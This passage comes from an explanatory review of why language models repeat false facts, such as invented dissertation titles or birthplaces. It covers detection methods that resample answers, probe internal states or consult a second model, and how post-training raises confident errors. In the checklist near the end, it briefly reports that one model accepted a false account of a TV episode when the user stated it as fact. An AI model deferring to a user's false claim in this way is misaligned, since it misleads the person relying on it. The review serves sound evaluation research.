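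The *cross-model probe* adds information from a second model, which Tan and colleagues call the verifier. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, and a second probe scores the verifier's internal state. The final score is

(1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the verifier,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that they chose using separate validation questions.

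The method relies on different models making different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This overlap is low partly because of the difference in size, since the larger model would have answered some of the questions correctly anyway.

In a separate test with answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the model's own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a verifier with 3 billion parameters raised the score to 0.836 with another Qwen model and 0.845 with a Llama model. Using Llama 3.1 70B as the verifier raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best weight was 1, so the final score did not use Qwen2.5 7B's internal state.

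The cross-model probe needs only one pass through the verifier, whereas sampling-based methods need many additional answers. But it requires graded answers for training and access to the internal states of both models, which commercial providers don't usually offer. Its accuracy also depends on the training questions. A probe of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.73 on self-consistent errors in SciQ when trained on TriviaQA, and 0.79 when trained on SciQ. Adding the verifier raised the TriviaQA-trained probe's score to 0.83.

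### Splitting error into bias and variance

Variation doesn't always shrink faster than repeated error as models grow. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* measures how widely its answers spread around that average. For multiple-choice questions, one way to split error into bias and variance is to write each answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error of an answer is then its squared distance from the right one, which is 2 for any wrong choice.

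This version can be calculated from two scores introduced earlier, the accuracy A and the expected agreement C:

error = 2(1 − A)

variance = 1 − C

bias² = 1 − 2A + C.

The table applies these formulas to a question with four options.

| Pattern of answers | Accuracy | Agreement | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the same wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
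| Right half the time, otherwise one wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three wrong answers, equally often | 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

A self-consistent error has bias and no variance. Inconsistent errors can have both, so variance does not measure all of the inconsistent error. In the last row, the model's answers keep changing, but two-thirds of the total error is bias because the average answer is far from the right one.

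Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, the general knowledge test that MMLU-Redux is based on. They collected 30 answers to each question, three with each of ten sets of worked examples. As a rough measure of difficulty, they grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned before answering. They grouped the questions differently for their main results, but report similar patterns across the groupings.

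In every group, total error fell as model size increased. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger models. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so variance's share stayed level or rose. This last trend was noisy. It also appeared in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models on MMLU.

A larger model's answers can agree with each other more often than a smaller model's even when variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has an average accuracy and agreement of 0.5 each. Its error is 1.0 and its variance is 0.5, or half of the error. If a larger model has an average accuracy of 0.8 and agreement of 0.75, its error is 0.4 and its variance is 0.25, or 63% of the error.

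On easy questions, the errors that remained in larger models were more systematic, as Tan and colleagues also found. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were less systematic. One likely reason is that hard questions need more reasoning, since Hägele and colleagues found that the length of a model's reasoning predicted the variance share better than the model's size did. A question about a birthplace usually needs little reasoning, so it probably follows the pattern for easy questions. A question that requires several facts in sequence may behave more like the hard ones.

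When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change.

### Current models

The best evidence on current models comes from tasks that are easy for people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, in 136 groups of four closely related tasks, and ran each prompt six times. From these runs, they calculated how often a model would be right on one attempt, and how often it would be right on all 16 attempts at a group, four per prompt.

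The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one attempt but averaged 86% when all 16 attempts had to be right. The table shows some of the 18 models. Its last column gives an estimate, derived from the published scores, of how often a model that fails a prompt once would also fail it on three more attempts.

| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 | Three more failures after a first |
|---|---|---|---|
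| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 52% |

GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 attempts right 92.4% of the time. If its failures had been spread at random over all its attempts, that figure would have been only about 70%, but they were concentrated on a few prompts. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in the 16-attempt score came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and about half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

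Failures were most persistent in the best model and least persistent in the weakest, but the other 16 models showed no clear trend. Their figures in the last column range from 56% to 71%, with strong and weak models throughout that range. These results give only limited support to the idea that errors become more persistent as models improve.

They also don't show whether the errors were self-consistent. The 16-attempt score requires the model to be both consistent and correct, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would score zero. If a model failed a prompt six times, it could have given the same wrong answer each time or six different ones.

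The companies have not published the sizes of these models, but they sell them in tiers, which are a rough guide to size. Higher tiers generally did better, with some exceptions. Google's mid-tier Gemini 4 Neon was right on all 16 attempts for 85.8% of the groups, compared with 80.5% for the flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, below the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.6%, largely because Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures.

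The amount of reasoning can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-6.2 Astra's 16-attempt score dropped from 92.4% to 74.3% at its lowest reasoning setting, below what GPT-6.1 Terra, a much lower-ranked model, scored at its highest setting. A comparison between sizes should therefore state the reasoning setting as well as the temperature.

The percentages themselves don't carry over to questions about people, places or works. Most of the prompts include an image, and mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also chose prompts that at least one model had failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on randomly chosen simple tasks.

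## Finding why a false detail repeats, and catching it

A model that repeats a false dissertation title has answered when it should have declined, and has given that title so much probability that nearly every sample contains it. Researchers have studied both failures by examining and altering what happens inside models. Their results help explain why repeated errors are hard to detect from a model's own output, and why external checks work better.

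### How a model recalls a fact

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of *layers* (Llama 3 8B has 32). Each layer updates the internal state that the model keeps for every token in the prompt. A mechanism called *attention* copies information from one token's state to the states of later tokens.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps by which a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Early layers build a representation of Obama at the tokens of his name. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts what comes next. Late layers then extract the attribute that the prompt asks for, and "Honolulu" becomes the most probable continuation.

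Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar path in Google's Gemma 2 models. They ran a model on a prompt about an entity it did not know and copied in internal states from a prompt about a known entity, one location at a time. The output shifted towards the known entity's answer when they copied states at the locations this account predicts.

The model completes all three steps before it samples the first token of its answer. Asking again therefore repeats that computation, apart from small rounding differences, and only the random draw changes. If the model assigns a very high probability to a false birthplace, it will give that birthplace nearly every time.

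### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, now several generations old, answers a question. They broke its internal states into *features*, patterns of activity that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular person or sport. One group of features, which they labelled "can't answer", appeared to be active by default whenever a user asked a question. Features for familiar people and topics suppressed this group.

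For example, when the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name and declined to answer. For Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and the model answered basketball. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question while the model was running, it named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified".

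This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but hasn't stored the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several of the "known answer" features were active on the Karpathy question, though less so than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too. Familiarity with his name seems to have been enough to trigger an answer, whether or not the model could recall one of his papers.

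These experiments probably captured only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The Karpathy example is a single answer, so it doesn't show how often the model would name the same paper.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the idea on many more entities. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out entities in between. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others almost exclusively on unknown ones, across all four types of entity.

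They then asked the assistant version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the main unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every time. Altering the model so it could not produce this feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the main known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

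Ferrando and colleagues strengthened a feature by adding about twice as much activity as the whole internal state normally contains at that point. The result shows that the feature can control refusals, but not how much it does so in ordinary use. The experiment that removed the feature is better evidence of its normal role.

Strengthening the same unknown-entity feature also made later parts of the model attend less to the name, even for known entities, while strengthening the known-entity feature made them attend more. So recognition may influence both whether the model answers and how much it uses what it has stored about the entity.

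### Recognition, accuracy and refusal

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compares recognition with accuracy in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model family. Brzezinka asked each model who 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes were, and sampled five answers for each. The second column below shows how well a probe of the model's internal state separated famous names from invented ones. The last two columns cover only the famous athletes.

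| Parameters | Recognition (AUROC) | All five answers right | Average semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 6 of 42 | 0.91 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 16 of 42 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 24 of 42 | 0.67 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 33 of 42 | 0.26 |

Even the smallest model distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but it rarely described the famous athletes without a mistake. Smaller models often identified the right person but added a false achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The largest model was more accurate and its answers varied much less, but it still made at least one error when describing 9 of the 42 athletes. The averages don't show whether it repeated the same false details about them.

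Recognition did not lead these models to decline either. Of 2,520 answers about all three groups of athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka's follow-up, covers twelve models, and only Gemma 4 12B declined without intervention. Adjusting one pattern in its internal state that tracks how familiar a name is raised refusals on well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and adjusting it in the other direction lowered refusals on unknown entities from 73% to zero. A model therefore needs a further step that turns unfamiliarity into a refusal, and most of the twelve seem to lack it.

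An internal signal that detects unknown names can make a model less likely to refuse. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes an internal pattern that perfectly separated fake entities from real ones. The pattern made words such as "fictional" less likely and "The", which tends to begin an invented answer, more likely.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why such signals fail. It compares the scores that ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave to their most likely opening for an answer and their most likely opening for a refusal. The parts of the model that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favour declining acted later and were often too weak to change the outcome. The models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, and they still favoured answering some of them after the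 declining parts were amplified a thousandfold. The study did not cover answerable questions that models get wrong, so it is only indirect evidence about false dissertation titles.

### False answers that come from real associations

Recognising a name can explain why a model answers, but not why it repeats the same false answer. Cheang and colleagues point to associations in the training text. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", and a model can use that link to wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". But a model that has no information about a person called Brenda Johnston may guess "Portland" as her birthplace without using any such link.

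People can make this kind of mistake too. The paper gives Obama studying in Chicago as its example of the same association producing a right answer, but he taught there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

To measure how common such errors are, Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 prompts to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and the correct answers came from Wikidata. The models used greedy decoding.

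To sort the wrong answers, they ran each prompt again with attention to the person's name blocked, so the rest of the model couldn't use the information there. They measured how much this changed the output probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as association-driven.

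| Answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Association-driven error | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Other error | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About one in six of Llama's errors were association-driven by this test. The threshold is strict because it is the average for right answers, so some right answers must fall below it too. But the test shows only that an answer depends on the name, not that it comes from a real fact about the person. For instance, a father often shares his child's surname, so blocking the name could also change a pure guess considerably.

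Cheang and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in their analysis. They used attention-blocking to define association-driven errors, so it was bound to affect those errors strongly when they later examined how each type of answer arises. For independent evidence, they corrupted the model's internal state at the name and at the last token of the prompt. Both changes strongly affected right answers and association-driven errors, but affected other errors much less.

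This removes only part of the circularity. A test for answers that depend on the name will tend to select those that change when the name's representation is damaged. It probably also favours errors where the model gives one answer a high probability, because blocking the name can change more in those cases. The test may therefore have selected errors that are hard to detect by resampling, whatever their cause.

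Association-driven errors were much more common for well-known people. The table shows Llama's results for the least and most popular of three groups, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

| Popularity of the person | Right | Association-driven error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Llama made about half as many errors on the most popular people as on the least popular, but association-driven errors made up 29% of its errors on the most popular people, compared with about 1% on the least popular. An evaluator who tests mainly obscure entities will therefore see few association-driven errors.

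These errors were also harder to detect. For each type of answer, Cheang and colleagues took 200 prompts and sampled five answers per prompt at temperature 0.7. They also tested other detectors on separate sets of correct and wrong answers. The table gives AUROC scores for distinguishing Llama's errors from its correct answers.

| Detector | Association-driven errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
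| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Probe of the last token's internal state | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The score of 0.62 for resampling is better than guessing, so at least some association-driven errors varied more than right answers did. Association-driven errors are therefore not the same as self-consistent errors, which Tan and colleagues define by whether they repeat, whatever their cause. The two groups probably overlap, but neither study measures how much.

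Cheang and colleagues then tried to train Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. In one version, they paired 1,000 questions that had produced association-driven errors with refusals, and kept the original answers to 1,000 questions it got right. The trained model declined only 33% of new questions in the association-driven group.

When they trained the model on other errors instead, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly and 28% of those in the association-driven group, so it was no more likely to decline an association-driven error than a right answer.

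### A repeated error with changing details

Newer models can make errors that look similar. In the Seinfeld episode *The Beard*, Jerry takes a lie-detector test because he won't admit to watching the soap opera *Melrose Place*. His friend George, a habitual liar, only gives him advice. For *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg sent Claude Opus 4.8 a misspelled message that correctly named Jerry. The model wrongly corrected the user in 19 of 30 attempts.

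In a typical reply, Claude said that George took the test, and it invented a girlfriend for him, a police officer called Gwen. Its successor, Opus 5, wrongly corrected the same message in only 2 of 30 attempts. Both times it made the same swap between Jerry and George, but it called the girlfriend Tara in one reply and Sheila in the other. Comparing these replies would expose the changing name more easily than the repeated swap.

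shubhamg suggests that people retell the episode in ways that fit George's character, and that the models learned this version. The tests did not examine the models' internal states, so this is a plausible guess. The results do show that the form of the question matters. When asked plainly who took the test, Opus 4.8 was wrong only once in 180 attempts. An evaluator who used only the plain question would have missed almost all of these errors.

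### Looking the claim up

Internal signals and repeated answers both did badly on association-driven errors, so Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against external sources. The check has to confirm the particular relation in the claim. Many pages mention both Obama and Chicago because the association is real, but a page supports the claim that he was born there only if it says so. A search for the title that Claude attributed to Karpathy would also find a real paper, and the mistake would show only in the paper's list of authors.

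A model with access to a search engine won't always use it to check. When shubhamg gave Opus 4.8 an optional search tool, the model tried to search in at most 17% of attempts, depending on the settings. Opus 5 tried to search in 8% of attempts at low reasoning effort and in all of them at high effort. The tool never returned any results, so these figures only show how often the models tried to search.

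Search can also hide what a model has stored. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the Seinfeld question correctly in a chat application by searching the web. Without tools, it was wrong in all 36 attempts, naming George 20 times and another character, Elaine, 16 times. To measure stored knowledge, an evaluator should therefore turn search off for the answers and do the lookup separately. Adding search results to the model's prompt would also complicate the consistency score. Ganesh and colleagues found that rewording a question can change which documents the model receives.

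### Asking a second model

A second model can help catch errors if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors, which suggests that a second model would expose most of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* gives a much less encouraging figure. Across every pair among 71 models, on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average.

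The two figures measure different things. The 9.6% is a share of the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent error, including those that Llama answered correctly. The 60% excludes every question that either model got right. Tan and colleagues also counted an error as shared only if Llama repeated it consistently, while the multiple-choice study compared one answer from each model.

Suppose the first model repeats a wrong answer on each of 100 questions, and the second model gives these made-up results.

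| Second model's answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right | 60 |
| Wrong, but different from the first model's | 20 |
| Same wrong answer, but not in every sample | 10 |
| Same wrong answer in every sample | 10 |

Tan and colleagues' definition gives 10%, because the models share 10 of 100 errors. The other definition gives 50%, because the models' most common answers match on 20 of the 40 questions that both get wrong. If the second model became more accurate, the 10% figure could fall while the 50% figure rose.

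Multiple choice also makes some agreement inevitable. With three wrong options, two models that choose among them at random will match a third of the time. We can remove this part by calculating

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the 60% figure, this gives (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.40. The study also compared 349 models on a harder set of questions, most with ten options. The models agreed on 42.3% of shared errors, compared with 12.7% by chance, for an adjusted figure of 0.34. Chance explains part of the agreement, but well under half of it on the harder questions.

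Some of the remaining agreement may come from the answer options. Question writers often include an attractive wrong answer, which several models may choose. An open question about a dissertation has no options, and two models that guess independently are very unlikely to invent the same title. But they could still both name a famous colleague's dissertation because of a shared association.

The 9.6% figure is closer to what an evaluator needs for a free-form claim. But it comes from only one pair of models, and it is probably too low for a single answer from the second model. The table shows how much the overlap matters, assuming that 90% of the first model's repeated answers are right and that the second model gives the same answer in 80% of those cases.

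| Errors the second model shares | First answer is right if they agree | First answer is right if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 67% |
| 40% | 95% | 75% |

When the models disagree in this example, the first answer is still more likely right than wrong, because the second model also makes mistakes. A disagreement is therefore a reason to look the claim up, not proof that it is false. If 100 of 1,000 repeated answers are wrong, an overlap of 10% would mean looking up 270 disagreements to find 90 of the errors. An overlap of 40% would mean looking up 240 to find 60.

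Choosing a second model from another company usually helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the two models' errors are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the two had no publicly stated connection. It is safer to measure how often two models make the same errors on questions with known answers before relying on the pair.

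Adding more models doesn't solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of ten options, and on six more, 36 did.

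Checking against a second model can still be more informative than drawing more samples from the first. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on their answerable and unanswerable questions. A method based on agreement between models had an average AUROC of 0.67 across their ten models, while semantic entropy averaged 0.53, barely better than guessing. Those questions test whether an answer exists, so the scores may differ for false details about known entities.

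Some systems use both approaches. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes a two-stage method that checks a model's answers against each other before comparing them with another model's. If such a system passes on only the answers that vary, a self-consistent error never reaches the second model. To catch these errors, it must also pass on at least some of the consistent answers. The survey also describes SAC3, which rewords the question and compares the answers of different models.

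Using a second model in place of an answer key is risky because it will accept errors it shares and reject right answers to questions it gets wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, such judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and underestimated that of stronger ones.

Agreement among several judges has the same weakness. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025), models agreed strongly about which claims were true, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The study did not establish how many of the models' labels were correct.

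### An order of checks for one suspect claim

Suppose a model's biography of a well-known chemist gives a dissertation title that may be false. An evaluator can check it in this order.

1. **Write the claim as a question.** Ask for the title of the chemist's doctoral dissertation, and include the years of birth and death so that the name is unambiguous. Don't include the suspect title.

2. **Look it up.** Start with a source that would record this particular fact, such as the catalogue of the university that awarded the degree. Check that it attributes the dissertation to the chemist, as the title may belong to someone else's work. If the source is clear, it settles the matter, and the remaining checks are useful only for finding out how the model fails.

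3. **Ask the same model again.** If the lookup is slow or inconclusive, ask the question about ten times in separate conversations with search turned off, then try several rewordings. If the titles vary, at most one of them can be right. If they all match, continue to the next check, because the model may be repeating an error.

4. **Ask a second model.** Choose one from a different developer, and preferably a larger one, as Tan and colleagues' results suggest. Don't show it the first model's answer: Opus 4.8 accepted the false version of the Seinfeld story when the user stated it as fact. If the second model gives a different title, search for both. If it gives the same one, the claim is more likely to be true but still needs a source.

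5. **Trace a false title.** If the title turns out to be wrong, search for where it does appear. It might belong to the chemist's supervisor or a close colleague, which would suggest that the model has confused two related people. In that case, it is worth checking what the model says about the other person's dissertation too.

6. **Record what remains unknown.** If no source confirms or contradicts the title, mark it as unverified, however many times the models have repeated it.

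## How training changes consistency and correctness

Language models learn most of what they know about people, places and works from raw text. A model trained only on this text is a *base model*. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often in three stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In *reinforcement learning*, it receives a reward for good responses, for example when a program confirms that it has solved a mathematics problem. These stages mostly teach behaviour rather than new facts, but they can change how often a model repeats a false birthplace and how often it declines to answer.

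### Confident errors before and after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared the base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Using greedy decoding, they asked each version 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers facts in Wikidata. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. A three-token answer at this threshold has a total probability of 0.95³, or 86%.

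The first three columns of figures below are from Huang and colleagues, and the last two follow from their counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Ratio | Confident answers that are right, base | Confident answers that are right, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 16 | 97% | 89% |
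| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20 | 96% | 77% |

Confident right answers also became more common, by a factor of about 2 to 4. Post-training therefore raised the probability of many answers, both right and wrong, but confident errors increased by a much larger factor. Almost all of the base models' confident answers were right, but for three of the post-trained models, about one in four was wrong.

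The ratios are less reliable than the direction of the change, because they divide by very small numbers. In another comparison in the same paper, Qwen3 8B made 92 confident errors before post-training and 924 after, a ratio of 10 rather than 35. Mistral 7B's count before post-training was 63 rather than 97. Confident errors rose sharply in both comparisons. They also appear to be real errors, since two annotators confirmed that 493 of a sample of 500 were false.

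The effect on correctness is much less clear. In the main comparison, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points after post-training, but in Huang and colleagues' breakdown by question set, it rose by 9 to 15 points for every model listed. They don't explain the conflict, so although the paper is good evidence that post-training produced more confident errors, it doesn't reliably show whether the models became less accurate.

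### Whether the confident errors repeat

An answer with a high probability should recur when a model is sampled again. Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling ten more answers to questions that had produced confident errors. The table shows how often the same false answer recurred.

| Temperature | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% |
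| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% |

The paper's headline figure of 68.4% is Mistral's result at temperature 0.7. Huang and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of the errors and in another as a share of the repeated answers. It would be comparable with Tan and colleagues' count of self-consistent errors only if it is a share of the errors. In that case, about 930 of Mistral's 1,366 confident errors would repeat. The base model made 97 confident errors, so even if all of them repeated, Mistral would have nearly ten times as many repeated errors.

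Errors like these are hard to find by resampling. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in post-trained ones. They don't state clearly which answers each figure covers, and the 0.51 may apply only to confident answers. In a separate test on confident answers alone, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen3 8B.

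Resampling can still detect a post-trained model's other errors well. Tan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.88 for semantic entropy on inconsistent errors in a post-trained Llama model. The fall to 0.51 shows only that resampling misses a group of errors that post-training can enlarge.

The output probabilities contained some information about errors that the repeated answers did not. Among confident answers, the spread of the model's final probabilities identified errors with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen3 8B. When Huang and colleagues discarded the least certain fifth of Mistral's confident answers, accuracy rose only slightly, from 74.6% to 77.7%.

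### Separating training from formatting

Developers usually wrap a question to an assistant in a chat format, which marks where the user's message begins and ends, while a base model gets plain text. The chat format itself could make answers more certain, so Huang and colleagues also tested post-trained models without it.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
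| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without chat formatting, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, which suggests that training changed the models themselves. But removing the format eliminated 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral, 66% for Qwen3 and 85% for Llama, so these counts don't support Huang and colleagues' claim that training caused most of the increase.

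The prompt for the base models also included an instruction to give only the entity's name, followed by two worked examples. The plain-text prompt for the post-trained models had neither. For a cleaner comparison, evaluators should give a base model and its post-trained version the same instruction and examples.

Results from successive stages of training are more convincing. Huang and colleagues tested four versions of Llama 3.1 8B from TÜLU 3, a series whose developers released a model after each stage.

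| Latest stage of training | Confident errors | Confident answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 63 | 96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 92% |
| Preference training | 621 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 87% |

Every stage added confident errors. The answers averaged about three tokens throughout, so changes in length can't explain the trend.

In a similar series for Mistral, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after preference training. The drop is misleading because the fine-tuned model had started to answer in whole sentences, and ordinary words such as "official" pulled down the average probability even when the name itself was nearly certain. With the threshold lowered to 0.80, the fine-tuned model made more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341. Comparing the probability of the answer's first token, or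 asking for the name alone, reduces the effect of answer length.

### Putting a limit on preference training

Huang and colleagues blame part of the increase on the objective used in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common form of preference training. For each pair of responses, let Δ be the increase in the log probability of the preferred response since this stage began, minus the increase for the rejected one. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

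−ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β is a positive constant. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training can always gain a little by widening the gap. If the model knows nothing that favours either response, it can still reduce the loss by making one of them more probable.

Their alternative stops rewarding the gap once it reaches a ceiling M:

−ln σ(min(βΔ, M)), where M = 3.8 exp(−H/ln V).

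Here H is the entropy of the original model's probabilities for the first token, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The ceiling is 3.8 when the original model was certain (H = 0), and it falls as H increases, which happens when the probability is spread over more tokens. Once βΔ passes the ceiling, the loss is constant, so the pair has no further effect on the model.

The standard objective's pull on a pair is proportional to σ(−βΔ), which falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.02 when βΔ reaches 3.8, a 96% drop. As we would expect, the limit mattered mainly in long training. The table shows the number of confident errors after repeated passes through the same 3,000 preference pairs. The starting model, a post-trained Mistral 7B, made 1,615.

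| Passes | Standard objective | With the limit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 21.3% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

Most of the 35.3% reduction comes from the model getting worse under the standard objective. After eight passes, the limited version made only 3.5% fewer confident errors than the starting model. It also kept accuracy at 47.6%, while accuracy under the standard objective fell to 43.8%. The limit can therefore prevent further damage during long preference training, but it does not undo the effects of earlier post-training. It made no difference to Qwen3 8B, which showed no runaway growth under the standard objective.

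### Confident errors and association-driven errors

In PopQA, confident errors were most common for entities with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month, which Huang and colleagues describe as middling to obscure. Cheang and colleagues found that association-driven errors, by contrast, were most common for the most popular people.

Different definitions probably explain much of the contrast. An error counts as confident if the model gives it a high probability, but it counts as association-driven only if blocking the model's attention to the name in the question shows that the answer depends strongly on that name. When Huang and colleagues asked when the University of San Diego opened, Mistral answered 1851 instead of 1949, with an average token probability of 0.98. A model could produce a plausible founding year like this from a general pattern, with very little information about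 the university.

Other confident errors look much more like Cheang and colleagues' examples. Qwen3 8B named Saskatoon, Saskatchewan's largest city, as the province's capital instead of Regina, and attributed *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* to Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré. Huang and colleagues sorted the false answers in their sample of 500, and in about 90% of them the model had substituted something related to the right answer, such as a better-known example or a contemporary. But a related answer can also be a guess, so sorting the answers can't replace the attention test.

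When models made confident errors about better-known facts, they often still ranked the right answer near the top. On TriviaQA, which Huang and colleagues treat as the more familiar set, the median rank of the right answer's first token among these errors was 5 for Qwen and 6 for Mistral. On PopQA, it was 16 and 42. This fits the idea that a strong association overrides a stored fact for familiar entities, while the fact is missing or very weakly stored for obscure ones.

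The popularity groups may also overlap, since some of the people Cheang and colleagues classed as popular could have fewer than 10,000 views a month. Researchers would need to apply both definitions to the same questions and models to find out how often the two kinds of error coincide.

### Wrong answers in place of abstentions

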